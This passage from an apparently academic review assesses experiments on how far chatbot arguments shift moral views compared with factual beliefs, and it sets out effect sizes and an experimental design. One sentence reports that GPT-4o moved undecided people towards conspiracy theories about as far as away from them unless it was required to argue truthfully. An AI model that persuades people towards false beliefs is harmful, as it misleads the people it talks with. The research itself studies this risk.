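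One such topic is whether people should be allowed to sell their kidneys, which puts a price on something many consider sacred. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested whether a chatbot could increase support for legal sales. In the first study, 632 Americans rated their attitude to a society with legal kidney sales from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Most then exchanged a few messages with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

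The chatbot argued from overall well-being, from moral duties and rights, from emotion, or by telling a story, such as one about a woman with kidney failure in a remote mountain village. Support rose by about 7 scale points on average but hardly changed in the control group. None of the four kinds of argument was clearly more persuasive than the others.

Arguments from rights and arguments from well-being had similar effects, but the two versions overlapped, so this is weak evidence on whether people with protected values think in terms of rules, as they are supposed to. In a sample conversation from the thesis, the chatbot arguing from rights said that people should control their own bodies, then added that legal sales would save lives.

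Sheen ran a second study with 867 people. About two thirds discussed kidney sales or free trade with GPT-4o, and the rest wrote a paragraph about their own view. The chatbot explained either why the participant's own political party supported the policy or why the other party opposed it. The table shows how much more attitudes changed in the chatbot groups than in the control groups.

| Study and time of measurement | People | Difference from control (d) | Statistically significant? |
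|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, same session | 632 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Study 1, one week later | 499 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Study 1, seven weeks later | 449 | 0.14 | No |
| Study 1, eighteen weeks later | 350 | 0.13 | No |
| Study 2, same session | 867 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Study 2, one week later | 678 | 0.13 | No |

Sheen concludes that the chatbot produced change that lasted for months, but a direct comparison with the control group at eighteen weeks found no significant difference. People who had talked with the chatbot were still significantly more favourable than at the start, and the control group was not, but this does not show that the two groups had changed by different amounts. Average support had risen from 3.95 to 4.27 in the chatbot group and fallen from 3.61 to 3.57 in the control group. The difference between those changes is 4.5 scale points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to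 11, so the effect may have disappeared completely or more than half of it may have remained.

The thesis also reports that only stories still had a significant effect after seven weeks. However, the result for stories was only just significant and the result for arguments from well-being just missed significance, so there is little reason to think that the effect of stories lasts longer.

The second study compared kidney sales, which many people find morally troubling, with free trade, a more ordinary policy question. Sheen had expected opinions on kidney sales to change more easily, because most people would not have thought much about the topic. Opinions on the two topics moved by about the same amount (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). With this many participants, the true difference could still be as large as 0.2 standard deviations more movement on kidney sales or 0.1 more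 on free trade.

We can't tell from this result whether moral conviction reduces persuasion, because neither study measured moral conviction or protected values. Some participants may have opposed free trade on moral grounds, because they thought it exploited foreign workers, and others may have had only practical worries about kidney sales. Opinions about kidney sales could also have been easier to change because the topic was unfamiliar to most people, but harder to change because of a taboo against selling body parts, and these two effects may have cancelled out. Some people with protected values may not have changed their opinions at all, which the average would not show.

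Eating meat is another topic that some people see in moral terms and others see as a matter of taste. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption after chatting with a large language model*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) had 101 people talk briefly with GPT-4o about eating meat. Afterward, participants were less committed to eating meat. They also believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and enjoyable did not weaken.

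A chatbot can use evidence to address both of the beliefs that weakened, for example by explaining that people can get enough protein from plants. It would be harder to convince someone that eating meat is unusual or that they dislike the taste. So the change in commitment might reflect new factual beliefs as much as a new moral view.

Karakaş and Jaeger present the study as preliminary. They compare ratings from before and after the conversation, and this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the arguments from regression to the mean or a wish to please the researchers. It also does not show how long the effect lasts. Commitment to eating meat is not a measure of moral conviction or of a protected value, since a person can be strongly committed to eating meat without thinking that anyone has a duty to eat it. On this topic, the people with the strongest moral convictions are probably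 vegetarians, and a harder test would be to have the chatbot argue that they should start eating meat.

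## Does correcting a fact change the moral attitude that rests on it?

Suppose Ben opposes euthanasia partly because he believes that doctors pressure disabled patients into it in countries where it is legal. A chatbot then shows him evidence that this rarely happens, and he accepts it. His opposition might weaken, or he might say that he is relieved but that doctors still must not kill.

### How beliefs add up to an attitude

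The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed an account of how beliefs and attitudes are connected, called the *expectancy-value model*. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, restate it with vaccination as an example. In simple terms, a person's attitude is the sum of their beliefs about something, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person cares about its subject:

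attitude = (weight 1 × belief 1) + (weight 2 × belief 2) + …

If only one belief changes, the attitude changes by the size of that change times the belief's weight. A weight can be negative, as when someone likes a policy less because they think it will be expensive.

Emma and Frank are hypothetical supporters of the death penalty. Both are fairly confident that executions deter murder, and both think murderers deserve to die. Emma bases half her support on deterrence, while Frank bases nearly all of his on *desert*, the idea that people should get the punishment they deserve. A chatbot then persuades them both that the evidence for deterrence is weak. The numbers are invented, and all ratings run from 0 to 100.

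| Invented example | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that executions deter murder | 80, then 60 | 80, then 60 |
| Weight on deterrence | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Agreement that murderers deserve to die | 80 | 80 |
| Weight on desert | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Support for the death penalty | 80, then 70 | 80, then 79 |

Emma's support falls by 10 points (20 × 0.5) and Frank's by 1 (20 × 0.05). Even if Frank gave up his belief in deterrence completely, his support would fall by only 4 points. His support changes less because deterrence has little to do with why he supports the death penalty, not because he is stubborn. He accepted the evidence as readily as Emma did. In a sample with nine Franks for every Emma, average support would fall by 1.9 points, which many experiments are too small to detect.

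The weights are hard to measure because people don't always know why they hold a view. Frank might say that deterrence is his main reason when he only adopted it later to defend a view he already held. Weights can also change during an argument. After she stops believing that deterrence works, Emma might decide that desert matters more than she had realised, and her support would hardly change.

People also differ in how sure they are of a belief. Li, Pasek and Krosnick (2025) take this into account in *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes*, a study of American attitudes to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Two people might both say that executions probably deter murder, one after reading a good deal about it and the other as a guess. If certainty gives a belief more weight, the first person's attitude to the death penalty depends more on that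 belief.

### Fact-checks that left attitudes unchanged

Long before chatbots, political scientists worried that false beliefs were distorting people's policy views. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) found that Americans were often wrong about welfare and confident in their mistakes. They argued that when such mistakes are widespread, the public can want very different policies from those it would want if correctly informed. That suggests correcting the mistakes should change what people want.

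Later experiments often corrected the belief without changing the attitude. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, showed people fact-checks of misleading claims that Donald Trump made in his 2016 convention speech and in a televised debate. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him.

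Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported a similar result on immigration in 2019. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In seven survey experiments over eleven years, telling people the correct figure lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration.

Under the expectancy-value model, a simple explanation is that these beliefs carried little weight. A voter who supports Trump for his tax policy can learn that Trump was wrong about crime and still have the same reason to support him. Someone who objects to immigration out of worry about wages may be just as worried after learning that there are fewer immigrants than they thought.

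But people might also protect an attitude by finding new reasons for it. In a passage quoted by the magazine Reason, Nyhan and colleagues note that Trump was famous for exaggerating, which may have prepared his supporters to rationalise their support. They add that they did not fact-check Hillary Clinton, so they cannot say how her supporters would have reacted. An unchanged average attitude does not show whether the corrected belief never mattered to people or whether they replaced it with another reason.

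The researchers also chose which facts to correct, and they could not know whether a participant's attitude depended on the crime rate or the number of immigrants.

### Finding the belief that matters

Patrick Liu and Yamil Velez dealt with this problem by asking each person which belief mattered. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), people described a deeply held political attitude, and a language model identified the belief they called central to it, their *focal belief*. The model then wrote a counterargument. Each person was randomly assigned to read an argument against their focal belief, an argument against a *distal belief* (one that was relevant to the attitude but that they had not mentioned), or a placebo text.

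For Ben, the focal belief might be that doctors pressure disabled patients. A distal belief might be that doctors often misjudge how long a dying patient has left, which is also a reason to be wary of euthanasia but not one he gave.

In experiments with two large online samples, arguments weakened both focal beliefs, which people had called central, and distal beliefs. According to Liu, these effects were still present ten days later. But arguments against focal beliefs changed people's attitudes more than arguments against distal beliefs did, and the change lasted longer.

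Arguments against people's focal beliefs could easily have been the less effective ones if people had defended those beliefs much more fiercely. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025), a handbook chapter on persuasion, notes that information about an existing belief may be more persuasive because it is relevant, but may also make the person defensive and inclined to argue back. The chapter adds that people mostly form their beliefs and attitudes on the spot, which is another reason to be careful about treating the weights as fixed.

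Liu and Velez assigned the arguments at random, so the difference between the groups comes from what people read. But the two kinds of argument may have differed in more than the weight of the belief they targeted. Someone who has just written about disabled patients will probably read a reply about disabled patients more closely than one about life expectancy. The focal argument might also reduce belief more, which would change the attitude more even if both beliefs carried the same weight.

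A belief that someone calls central to a moral attitude may not be purely factual. An opponent of abortion might say that her view rests on the belief that a fetus is a person, which evidence alone cannot settle. If people named beliefs like that, a change in their attitudes would not show the effect of correcting a fact.

Another experiment by Liu and Velez also suggests that messages are more persuasive when they address what people care about. They created campaign advertisements for a hypothetical election and matched some to issues that voters had called important. According to Liu, the matched advertisements raised support for the candidate by more than 10 percentage points compared with a generic advertisement that had done well in earlier tests. Matching advertisements to voters' personality or demographic group had mixed results. The advertisements were not corrections, though, so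 voters may have learned that the candidate shared their priorities without changing any belief about the issue itself.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations changed attitudes more when people said they had learned more from them (a correlation of 0.85). But how much people said they learned did not predict whether they took actions such as signing a petition (a correlation of −0.16). The reported significance levels imply that each correlation is based on only about eight data points, so neither figure is precise. Telling the model to use information also changed attitudes more than other instructions did, but it had no such advantage for actions. Emma might therefore come to doubt the death penalty after learning about deterrence and still not sign a petition against it.

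### Conspiracy theories about Jews

One AI experiment measured both a factual belief and an attitude that might depend on it. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. People who believed more of the theories tended to see Jews less favourably, and this link was stronger than for conspiracy theories that did not involve Jews.

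The procedure closely resembled that of the earlier conspiracy experiments. One group discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to focus mostly on facts. A second group discussed working from home. A third group had the same conversation as the second, then read a warning that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The warning gave no evidence against the theory.

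The table shows how ratings differed after the dialogue, in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Compared with unrelated conversation | Compared with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the theory | 13.1 lower (10.5 to 15.7) | 9.3 lower (6.4 to 12.1) |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | 1.0 higher (0.6 lower to 2.5 higher) | 0.5 higher (1.0 lower to 1.9 higher) |
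| Favourability, the 266 people who began below 50 | 7.3 higher (3.5 to 11.2) | 6.1 higher (2.1 to 10.0) |

Belief fell by about as much as in the earlier conspiracy experiments, even though these theories have a long history and close ties to prejudice. It fell somewhat less among the strongest believers and among people with the least favourable views of Jews.

Overall, participants' attitudes toward Jews did not change significantly, which matches the result of the fact-checking experiments. Nearly four in five initially rated Jews at 50 or higher, despite believing an antisemitic theory. Someone can believe that the Rothschilds secretly run the banks without applying this to Jews in general, and giving up the theory would then make little difference to how they see Jews. People whose ratings were already high also had less room to move up.

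Among the 266 people who began below 50, favourability rose about 7 points relative to those who had the unrelated conversation. Rabb and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase, which implies they started at around 29 and ended at around 37 if nothing else had changed. Most of their dislike remained. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the difference, since it would have affected all three groups.

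In the expectancy-value model, a change of 7.3 points in attitude for 13.1 points in belief implies a weight of about 0.56. For the whole sample, the same calculation gives 0.07. These figures are rough, partly because belief fell less among people with the lowest opinion of Jews. They are also valid only if the dialogue changed attitudes solely by changing belief in the theory. Claude might also have made participants more sympathetic to Jews in another way, such as by describing what these theories had led to in the past.

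The warning helps rule out the possibility that people raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. People who read the warning could have guessed this too, but their ratings changed much less.

It is less clear how long the change in attitude lasted. About five weeks later, 896 of the participants returned. In the group that had discussed their theory, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and was now 70.3. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained, both for belief and for favourability among those who had begun with an unfavourable view.

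Rabb and colleagues reached this estimate by testing whether the people whose ratings changed most during the experiment still showed the largest changes five weeks later. But that can happen without any persuasion. If someone carelessly rated Jews lower than they meant to at the start, both of their later ratings would probably be higher. When the researchers directly compared the groups at the follow-up, they still found a significant effect on belief, but not on favourability among people who had begun with an unfavourable view. With so few people in that comparison, the effect could have faded or just been too small to detect.

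The experiment shows that facts can weaken a prejudice in some people who hold it, at least for a while, but it did not measure moral conviction. Ben's view of euthanasia may depend less on facts.

### The gap between facts and moral conclusions

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone.

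Even if executions do not deter murder, concluding that they are wrong also requires a moral premise, such as that the state may kill someone only if this protects other people. Frank rejects that premise, so he can accept every study of deterrence and still support the death penalty without contradicting himself.

Some philosophers think a moral conclusion can follow from facts alone. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay him. Critics reply that the argument relies on an unstated moral premise, that people ought to keep their promises. Even if Searle was right about promises, it is hard to see how a similar argument could get from crime statistics to a verdict on the death penalty.

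The weights in the expectancy-value model play a similar role to Hume's missing premise, because they determine how a fact affects the attitude. But Hume's point was about logic, while the model describes how people form attitudes. People can ignore a conclusion that follows from their beliefs, or change their minds for logically irrelevant reasons.

Together, the two ideas suggest that AI argument should move moral views most where they rest on disputed facts. If Ben objects mainly because he thinks doctors put pressure on disabled patients, good evidence about how often this happens could change his mind, though accurate evidence gives him no reason to change it if he is right about the pressure. The same evidence should make little difference if he objects mainly because he thinks doctors must never kill.

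Liu and Velez's results fit this prediction well, because they identified the important belief before arguing against it. The antisemitism experiment also fits, but less directly, since Rabb and colleagues did not ask people how much their view of Jews depended on the theory. Costello and colleagues found that the dialogue had much less effect without facts and reasoning. This shows that evidence helps to change factual beliefs, but not that a moral view would change as a result.

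The unsuccessful fact-checks also fit the prediction, but they support it only weakly. If an attitude doesn't change, one can always say afterwards that the belief carried little weight, and if it does change, that the belief carried a lot. The prediction is only useful if researchers estimate the weight beforehand.

Factual correction explains the results of the moral dilemma experiments less well, because the chatbots had few disputed facts to correct. Yet about a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants reversed their verdict, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, chatbots substantially changed how people judged 20 dilemmas.

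Some of this movement could still come from changes in factual beliefs, because people do not always believe what a dilemma tells them. A participant might suspect that pushing a man off a bridge wouldn't stop a trolley, and a chatbot that keeps repeating that five people will otherwise die could reduce that doubt. Researchers could check by asking participants before and after the argument how likely they think each outcome is.

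A more natural explanation is that the arguments changed how much weight people gave to different moral considerations. A chatbot can ask someone to think harder about the five people on the track, or about what it means to use a man's body as a brake. The person may then care more about that consideration without having learned anything new about the case. This would also explain why Lyu and colleagues found tentative signs of lower support for policies that their rule-based chatbot had never discussed.

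Hume denied that facts alone can settle a moral question, but an argument can also use the moral views people already hold as premises. If Ben thinks a doctor may switch off a ventilator at a patient's request but may not give a lethal injection at a patient's request, a chatbot can ask him what makes the two cases different. If he cannot find a difference that matters to him, he has a reason to reconsider one of the two views, even though no fact about either case has changed. The argument doesn't settle which view he should give up, and he might decide that doctors should not switch off ventilators either.

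## Set side by side, do the studies show a real gap?

Chatbots have changed people's ratings of conspiracy theories, political policies and moral dilemmas. If moral views resist argument more than factual beliefs do, they should have moved less. The table gives the main results in scale points, relative to a control group where the experiment had one. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Study | View, and who chose it | Model, year of paper | People | Control | Change (scale points) | Switched sides | Last follow-up |
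|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theory; participant | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | 2,190 | Unrelated chat | 16.8 and 12.3 | 27.4% (controls 2.4%) | Two months: no detectable loss |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theory; participant | GPT-5.2, 2026 | 903 | Unrelated chat | 13.1 | 23.1% (controls 1.5%) | – |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theory or other doubtful belief; participant | GPT-4o, 2025 | 955 | None | 10 and 5 | – | – |
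| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issue; researchers | 19 models, 2025 | 76,977 responses | No persuasive chat | 9.4 (15.2 among those who disagreed) | – | One month: 36–42% left |
| Argyle and colleagues | Immigration or politics in schools; researchers | GPT-4, 2025 | 3,681 | Unrelated text or chat | 2.5 to 4 | – | – |
| Velez and Liu, Experiment 3 | Political issue they cared about; participant | GPT-3.5, 2024 | 2,000 | Unrelated text | 8.5 | – | – |
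| Sheen, Study 1 | Kidney sales; researcher | GPT-3.5, 2025 | 632 | Wrote about own view | About 7 | – | 18 weeks: not significant |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Immorality of an event; researchers | Doubao 1.5 Pro, 2026 | 53 | Unrelated chat, same people | 16 up, 6 down | – | Two weeks: size unclear |
| Landes and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Everyday dilemma; researchers | GPT-4o, 2026 | 490 | None | 6 or 18, depending on the advice | – | – |
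| Tamura and colleagues | Trolley dilemmas; researchers | GPT-4o, 2026 | 130 | None | – | 32% and 37% | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | 20 dilemmas; researchers | GPT-4o, 2026 | 124, then 274 | None, then no chatbot | – | – | Two weeks: 70–80% left |

Belief in conspiracy theories moved by 10 to 17 points, political attitudes by about 3 to 15, and moral judgments of particular cases by 6 to 18. The ranges overlap so much that the table shows no clear gap between factual and moral views. The effects differed more in how long they lasted, and conspiracy beliefs stayed changed for longer than political attitudes. But no experiment on moral cases followed people for longer than about two weeks, so we don't know how long changes in those judgments would last.

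### What the conversions hide

The Hong Kong experiment used a scale from 1 to 9, so each step equals 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot's case for leniency lowered the average rating by 0.50 steps (about 6 points), and its case for a stricter view raised it by 1.25 steps (about 16 points). The 13-point change for conspiracy theories in the GPT-5.2 experiment falls between the two.

One of these comparisons is fairer than it looks, because the two sets of ratings happened to start at almost the same level. Moral ratings of the events that the chatbot tried to excuse began at 7.48, equivalent to 81 on a scale from 0 to 100, and belief in the conspiracy theories began at 80.5. The moral ratings fell less than half as far as the conspiracy beliefs.

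Lyu and colleagues' scores for moral inclinations can't be converted to the same scale as the other studies' results. A standardised effect (d), which researchers often use to compare results from different scales, would be misleading here.

The conspiracy experiments admit only people who rate their theory at 50 or above on a scale from 0 to 100. This can make the effect larger in standard deviations even if people are no easier to persuade. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be about 29 points, and a fall of 13 points would be 0.45 standard deviations. If they were spread evenly from 50 to 100, the standard deviation would be about 14 points, and the same fall would be 0.9 standard deviations.

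In the standard version of the dialogue in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 afterwards. The average fall of 10.9 points gives a d of 0.70 when divided by the first figure and 0.44 when divided by the second.

d exaggerates the moral results as well as the conspiracy results, because the moral ratings are even more tightly bunched than the conspiracy ratings. The Hong Kong researchers also sorted ratings into high and low and averaged each person's ratings over several events, which evens out some of the differences between people.

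| What the chatbot argued against | Change (scale points) | Standard deviation of first ratings | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory (GPT-5.2) | 13.1 | About 15 | 0.88 |
| A harsh view of an immoral event | 5.9 | 8.6 | 0.69 |
| A mild view of an immoral event | 15.6 | 11.2 | 1.40 |

Conspiracy beliefs shifted 2.2 times as far as harsh moral views in scale points, but only 1.3 times as far in standardized effect size (d). Scale points are better for this comparison, though a point on a confidence scale isn't equivalent to a point on a wrongness scale.

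### What else could create or hide a gap

People in the conspiracy experiments defended a theory of their own, while people in the dilemma experiments judged cases that researchers had picked. Most of the moral judgments in the table were therefore probably held less strongly than most of the factual beliefs. If strong views are harder to change, this difference would make moral judgments look easier to change than they are, and could hide a real gap.

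That makes the harsh moral views more puzzling, since they moved less than the conspiracy theories even though they concerned somebody else's manager or teacher. The chatbot's instructions may explain this. The Hong Kong researchers told it to invite the user to make a minor adjustment, and that the change did "not have to be too drastic". They also told it to avoid taking sides and to end each turn with a question. The conspiracy chatbots, by contrast, were told to persuade people that their theory was unsupported. A firmer case for leniency might well have moved people further.

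The studies also differ in how far participants' views could move. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the issues for their first experiment partly because public support was moderate, while nearly everyone in Velez and Liu's experiments started at or near the top of the scale. This difference matters less for the harsh moral views and the conspiracy theories, since both could fall by about 80 points. Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for the reversals in Tamura and colleagues' study, which had no control group.

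Counting reversals also makes results depend on how close people start to the middle of the scale. Suppose a chatbot lowers ten people's ratings of a conspiracy theory from 80 to 60 out of 100. Each has moved 20 points, but none has switched sides. If ten others drop from 55 to 45, they move half as far and all of them switch. On Tamura and colleagues' six-point scale, a single step could be enough for a reversal. So a third of people reversing their verdict on a trolley dilemma is not necessarily a bigger change than a quarter of believers rejecting their conspiracy theory.

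The studies also had different participants. More than half of Tamura and colleagues' participants were over 65. In the footbridge dilemma, the older people who reversed their verdict had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who kept theirs. A group like this might also respond differently to an argument about the moon landing, but nobody has tested moral and factual arguments on the same older adults.

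A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory usually has the experts and most of the evidence on its side, but there is no such consensus on euthanasia. Yet GPT-4o moved undecided people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. Its case for a theory became much weaker only when it had to argue truthfully. An honest model may therefore have an advantage on many factual questions that it lacks on contested moral ones.

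The arguments against a conspiracy theory may also be less familiar than those on a moral question. Ben has probably heard the case for euthanasia many times, but few people who believe in a moon hoax will have heard about the rod in the flag. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people whether they had heard many arguments against their theory and had discussed it with people who disagreed. Each step up a five-point scale went with an effect 0.6 points smaller, but the interval ran from 3.6 points smaller to 2.3 points larger. If the effect shrank by 3.6 points per step, it would fall by about 14 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, which is the whole effect.

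A related question gave a clearer result. People who rated the counterarguments they had heard as weaker moved less, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. They may have been harder to impress, or have heard better answers to those counterarguments than others had.

Finally, newer models may be more persuasive. In the British political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.8 for the March 2025 version. They attribute the difference to the training that developers do after a model has learned from its main body of text. The dates in the table don't reliably show which models are new. Lyu and colleagues registered their plans in October 2024, and Tamura and colleagues generated their arguments that autumn, but both papers appeared in 2026.

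Since then, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has tested AI on social and political issues against much tougher competition, elite debaters who included four world champions. But GPT-5.2 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. A newer model might therefore raise the figures for moral and political views while barely changing those for conspiracy theories, or it might make little difference to either.

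### Testing the same people on both kinds of view

Comparing two kinds of view within one experiment avoids many of these problems, because the people, the scale and the procedure stay the same. Sheen's chatbot moved opinions on kidney sales and free trade by similar amounts, but each person got only one topic. Velez and Liu tested the same people on two issues, but both were political. An older experiment without AI comes closer to comparing facts with values.

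*Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* (Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris, 2016) recruited 40 committed liberals aged 18 to 39 in the Los Angeles area. All of them had strongly agreed (6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7) with at least eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and at least eight non-political ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb".

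Participants then lay in a brain scanner and read the 16 statements one at a time. After each statement, they saw five short challenges to it, each for ten seconds. They then saw the statement again and had 12 seconds to rate how strongly they now believed it.

Belief in the political statements fell by 0.31 of a step (about 5 points), and belief in the non-political ones fell by 1.28 steps (about 21 points), with each step worth 16.7 points on the scale. About seven weeks later, 34 of the participants rated the statements again. Their political beliefs were still 3 points below where they started, and their non-political beliefs were 12.5 points below.

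This is the largest gap in any of the experiments, and differences between people cannot explain it. Participants who changed their political beliefs more also tended to change their non-political beliefs more (a correlation of 0.52), so some people seem easier to persuade in general.

But a political belief isn't necessarily a moral conviction. "Taxes on the wealthy should generally be increased" might express a moral conviction or a view about what is good for the economy, and Kaplan and colleagues did not ask which. They point out that most of the political statements recommended a policy, while most of the non-political ones made factual claims, which evidence could address more directly. For example, the statement that Edison invented the light bulb looks doubtful once a reader learns that other inventors had made electric lamps before him. Participants' belief in that statement changed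 the most, and their belief in the one on abortion changed the least.

The political challenges may simply have been less convincing. To make all the challenges forceful, the researchers exaggerated or distorted some facts. In one, they claimed that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when it had fewer. People who follow politics closely are more likely to notice such distortions and have an answer ready. Participants who found the challenges more credible changed their beliefs more, but being persuaded could also have led them to rate the challenges as more credible.

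Part of the gap could also have arisen without any persuasion. The researchers picked only statements that people had rated 6 or 7, and included no unchallenged statements for comparison. Committed liberals will probably give abortion rights the same rating every week, but their confidence in the benefits of a daily multivitamin may vary more, so a high first rating is more likely to fall the next time. The marker on the rating scale also started in the middle each time, which might have pulled uncertain answers towards the middle.

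The sample was small and included no conservatives, so we don't know whether other groups would show the same difference. In the brain scans, political challenges produced more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in thinking about oneself. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that people were defending part of their identity, but they note that these regions also help to retrieve memories. Participants might instead have been remembering a good reply.

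### Three explanations

Moral content might itself make a view harder to change. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues and the comparison between harsh moral views and conspiracy theories that started at the same point both fit this explanation. But both also have other plausible explanations, such as unfamiliar facts in one case and a chatbot that argued timidly in the other. The dilemma experiments count against any strong version of the idea, because chatbots changed many verdicts about killing one person to save others, even though those verdicts were moral too.

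Another possibility is that commitment protects a view, whether moral or factual. By commitment I mean more than agreement. Anna's theory is part of how she sees herself, whereas someone can be certain that Edison invented the light bulb without caring much about it. In *Just the Facts*, the dialogue worked even on the fifth of participants who were surest of their theory, but the estimated effect was smaller for people who called theirs very important. Tamura and colleagues found that less confident people were more likely to reverse their verdict on the switch.

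Commitment is unlikely to explain the whole result from Los Angeles, though. Non-political beliefs there, such as those about the light bulb, moved four times as far as political ones, such as those about abortion. But among conspiracy believers, the effect was only one and a half times as large for less important theories as for important ones in the GPT-5.2 experiment, and perhaps two or three times as large in the 2024 experiments.

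The difference could come from how much new, relevant evidence is available. A chatbot had much less effect on belief in conspiracy theories when it couldn't use facts, and chatbots that made more checkable claims changed political attitudes more. Liu and Velez also changed attitudes more by addressing the belief that a person had called central. On this account, Anna's view shifts more than Ben's because there is more relevant evidence that she doesn't already know.

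The dilemmas are hard for this explanation to account for, since a chatbot can add few facts to a story about a trolley. Landes and colleagues even found that advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without them. One could reply that a new moral consideration, such as a comparison with switching off a ventilator, also counts as evidence. But if anything that changes someone's mind counts as new evidence, no result could disprove the explanation. To test it, researchers would need to identify which arguments are new and relevant before seeing how people respond to them.

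Commitment and evidence both have some direct support as explanations for resistance, and they can operate together. The case for moral content is weaker, mainly because researchers have not yet tested the same AI treatment on moral and factual views that people hold with equal commitment.

### An experiment that could separate them

Such an experiment would cross the type of view (moral or factual) with the person's commitment to it (weak or strong). Before any conversation, participants would rate a long list of statements for agreement, importance, certainty and moral conviction. They would also say which arguments against each statement they had already heard.

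Each participant would then discuss one factual and one moral view with the same model, which would argue against both for the same length of time. The two views could come from the same issue. Ben might discuss whether doctors put pressure on disabled patients, and then whether euthanasia would be wrong even without that pressure. A random draw would decide whether a participant discussed two views they cared about deeply or two they cared little about. A control group would rate the same kinds of view but chat about something else.

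Half of the people who heard arguments would hear points new to them, and the other half would hear only points they already knew. The table gives invented results, in scale points relative to the control group, to show how the explanations differ.

| If this explanation is right | Factual, weak | Factual, strong | Moral, weak | Moral, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content resists | 14 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
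| Commitment resists | 14 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| New evidence decides: new points | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| New evidence decides: familiar points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Real results would probably be a mixture, so the experiment has to be large enough to detect a modest gap, say 5 points. Importance made about that much difference in the GPT-5.2 experiment. The confidence intervals from that experiment imply that people's second ratings vary by about 20 points around what their first ratings predict.

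Suppose first that each person discussed only one view. The researchers would compare four averages (factual and moral, with and without arguments), each from a quarter of the participants. With *N* participants, the standard error of the gap would be 4 × 20 ÷ √*N*. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

*N* = (2.8 × 4 × 20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 2,000

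Having everyone discuss both kinds of view reduces this number, because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's changes on the two kinds of view were uncorrelated, about 1,000 people would be enough. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the Los Angeles experiment, about 500 would be enough. But that correlation came from averages over eight statements and would probably be lower for single views, so 1,000 is the safer figure.

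Testing whether commitment protects moral views more than factual ones would take about four times as many people, or 4,000, because the test compares one gap with another. Half of them would hear arguments, and those 2,000 would also be enough to test whether new arguments narrow or widen the gap between moral and factual views by 5 points. All these figures assume that moral ratings vary about as much as ratings of conspiracy theories. A pilot study could check that assumption.

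The hardest part would be making the arguments comparable. Velez and Liu found that people rate arguments for their own side much higher, at least on issues they care about. Participants' ratings therefore would not show whether the model had argued equally well on both topics. People with no firm view on either topic could rate the arguments beforehand. Even then, researchers could randomly choose which of Ben's views to discuss, but they could not randomly assign how committed he is to them. He may also have thought most about his strongest views, and that could explain a difference between his strong and weak ones.

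## What does acceptance or rejection after argument show on a moral question?

Even a perfect version of that experiment would show only how far people's views move. An evaluator who uses the endorsement test also needs to know whether they move towards the right verdicts. Suppose a model's argument convinces Ben that euthanasia is permissible for a dying patient in severe pain. How much more confident should the evaluator be that this verdict is right?

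### How much one person's answer is worth

Ben's agreement with a moral verdict is evidence that the verdict is right only if people who hear the model's argument accept right verdicts more often than wrong ones. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the rate at which people accept right verdicts divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. If the ratio is 1, his agreement is no evidence at all. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly his agreement supports the verdict.

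Suppose, for illustration, that people accept 40% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.33. Out of 200 verdicts, half of them right, people would accept 40 right ones and 30 wrong ones. Of those 70 accepted verdicts, 40 are right, which is 57%. Ben's change of mind therefore raises the evaluator's confidence that the model's verdict is right only from 50% to 57%.

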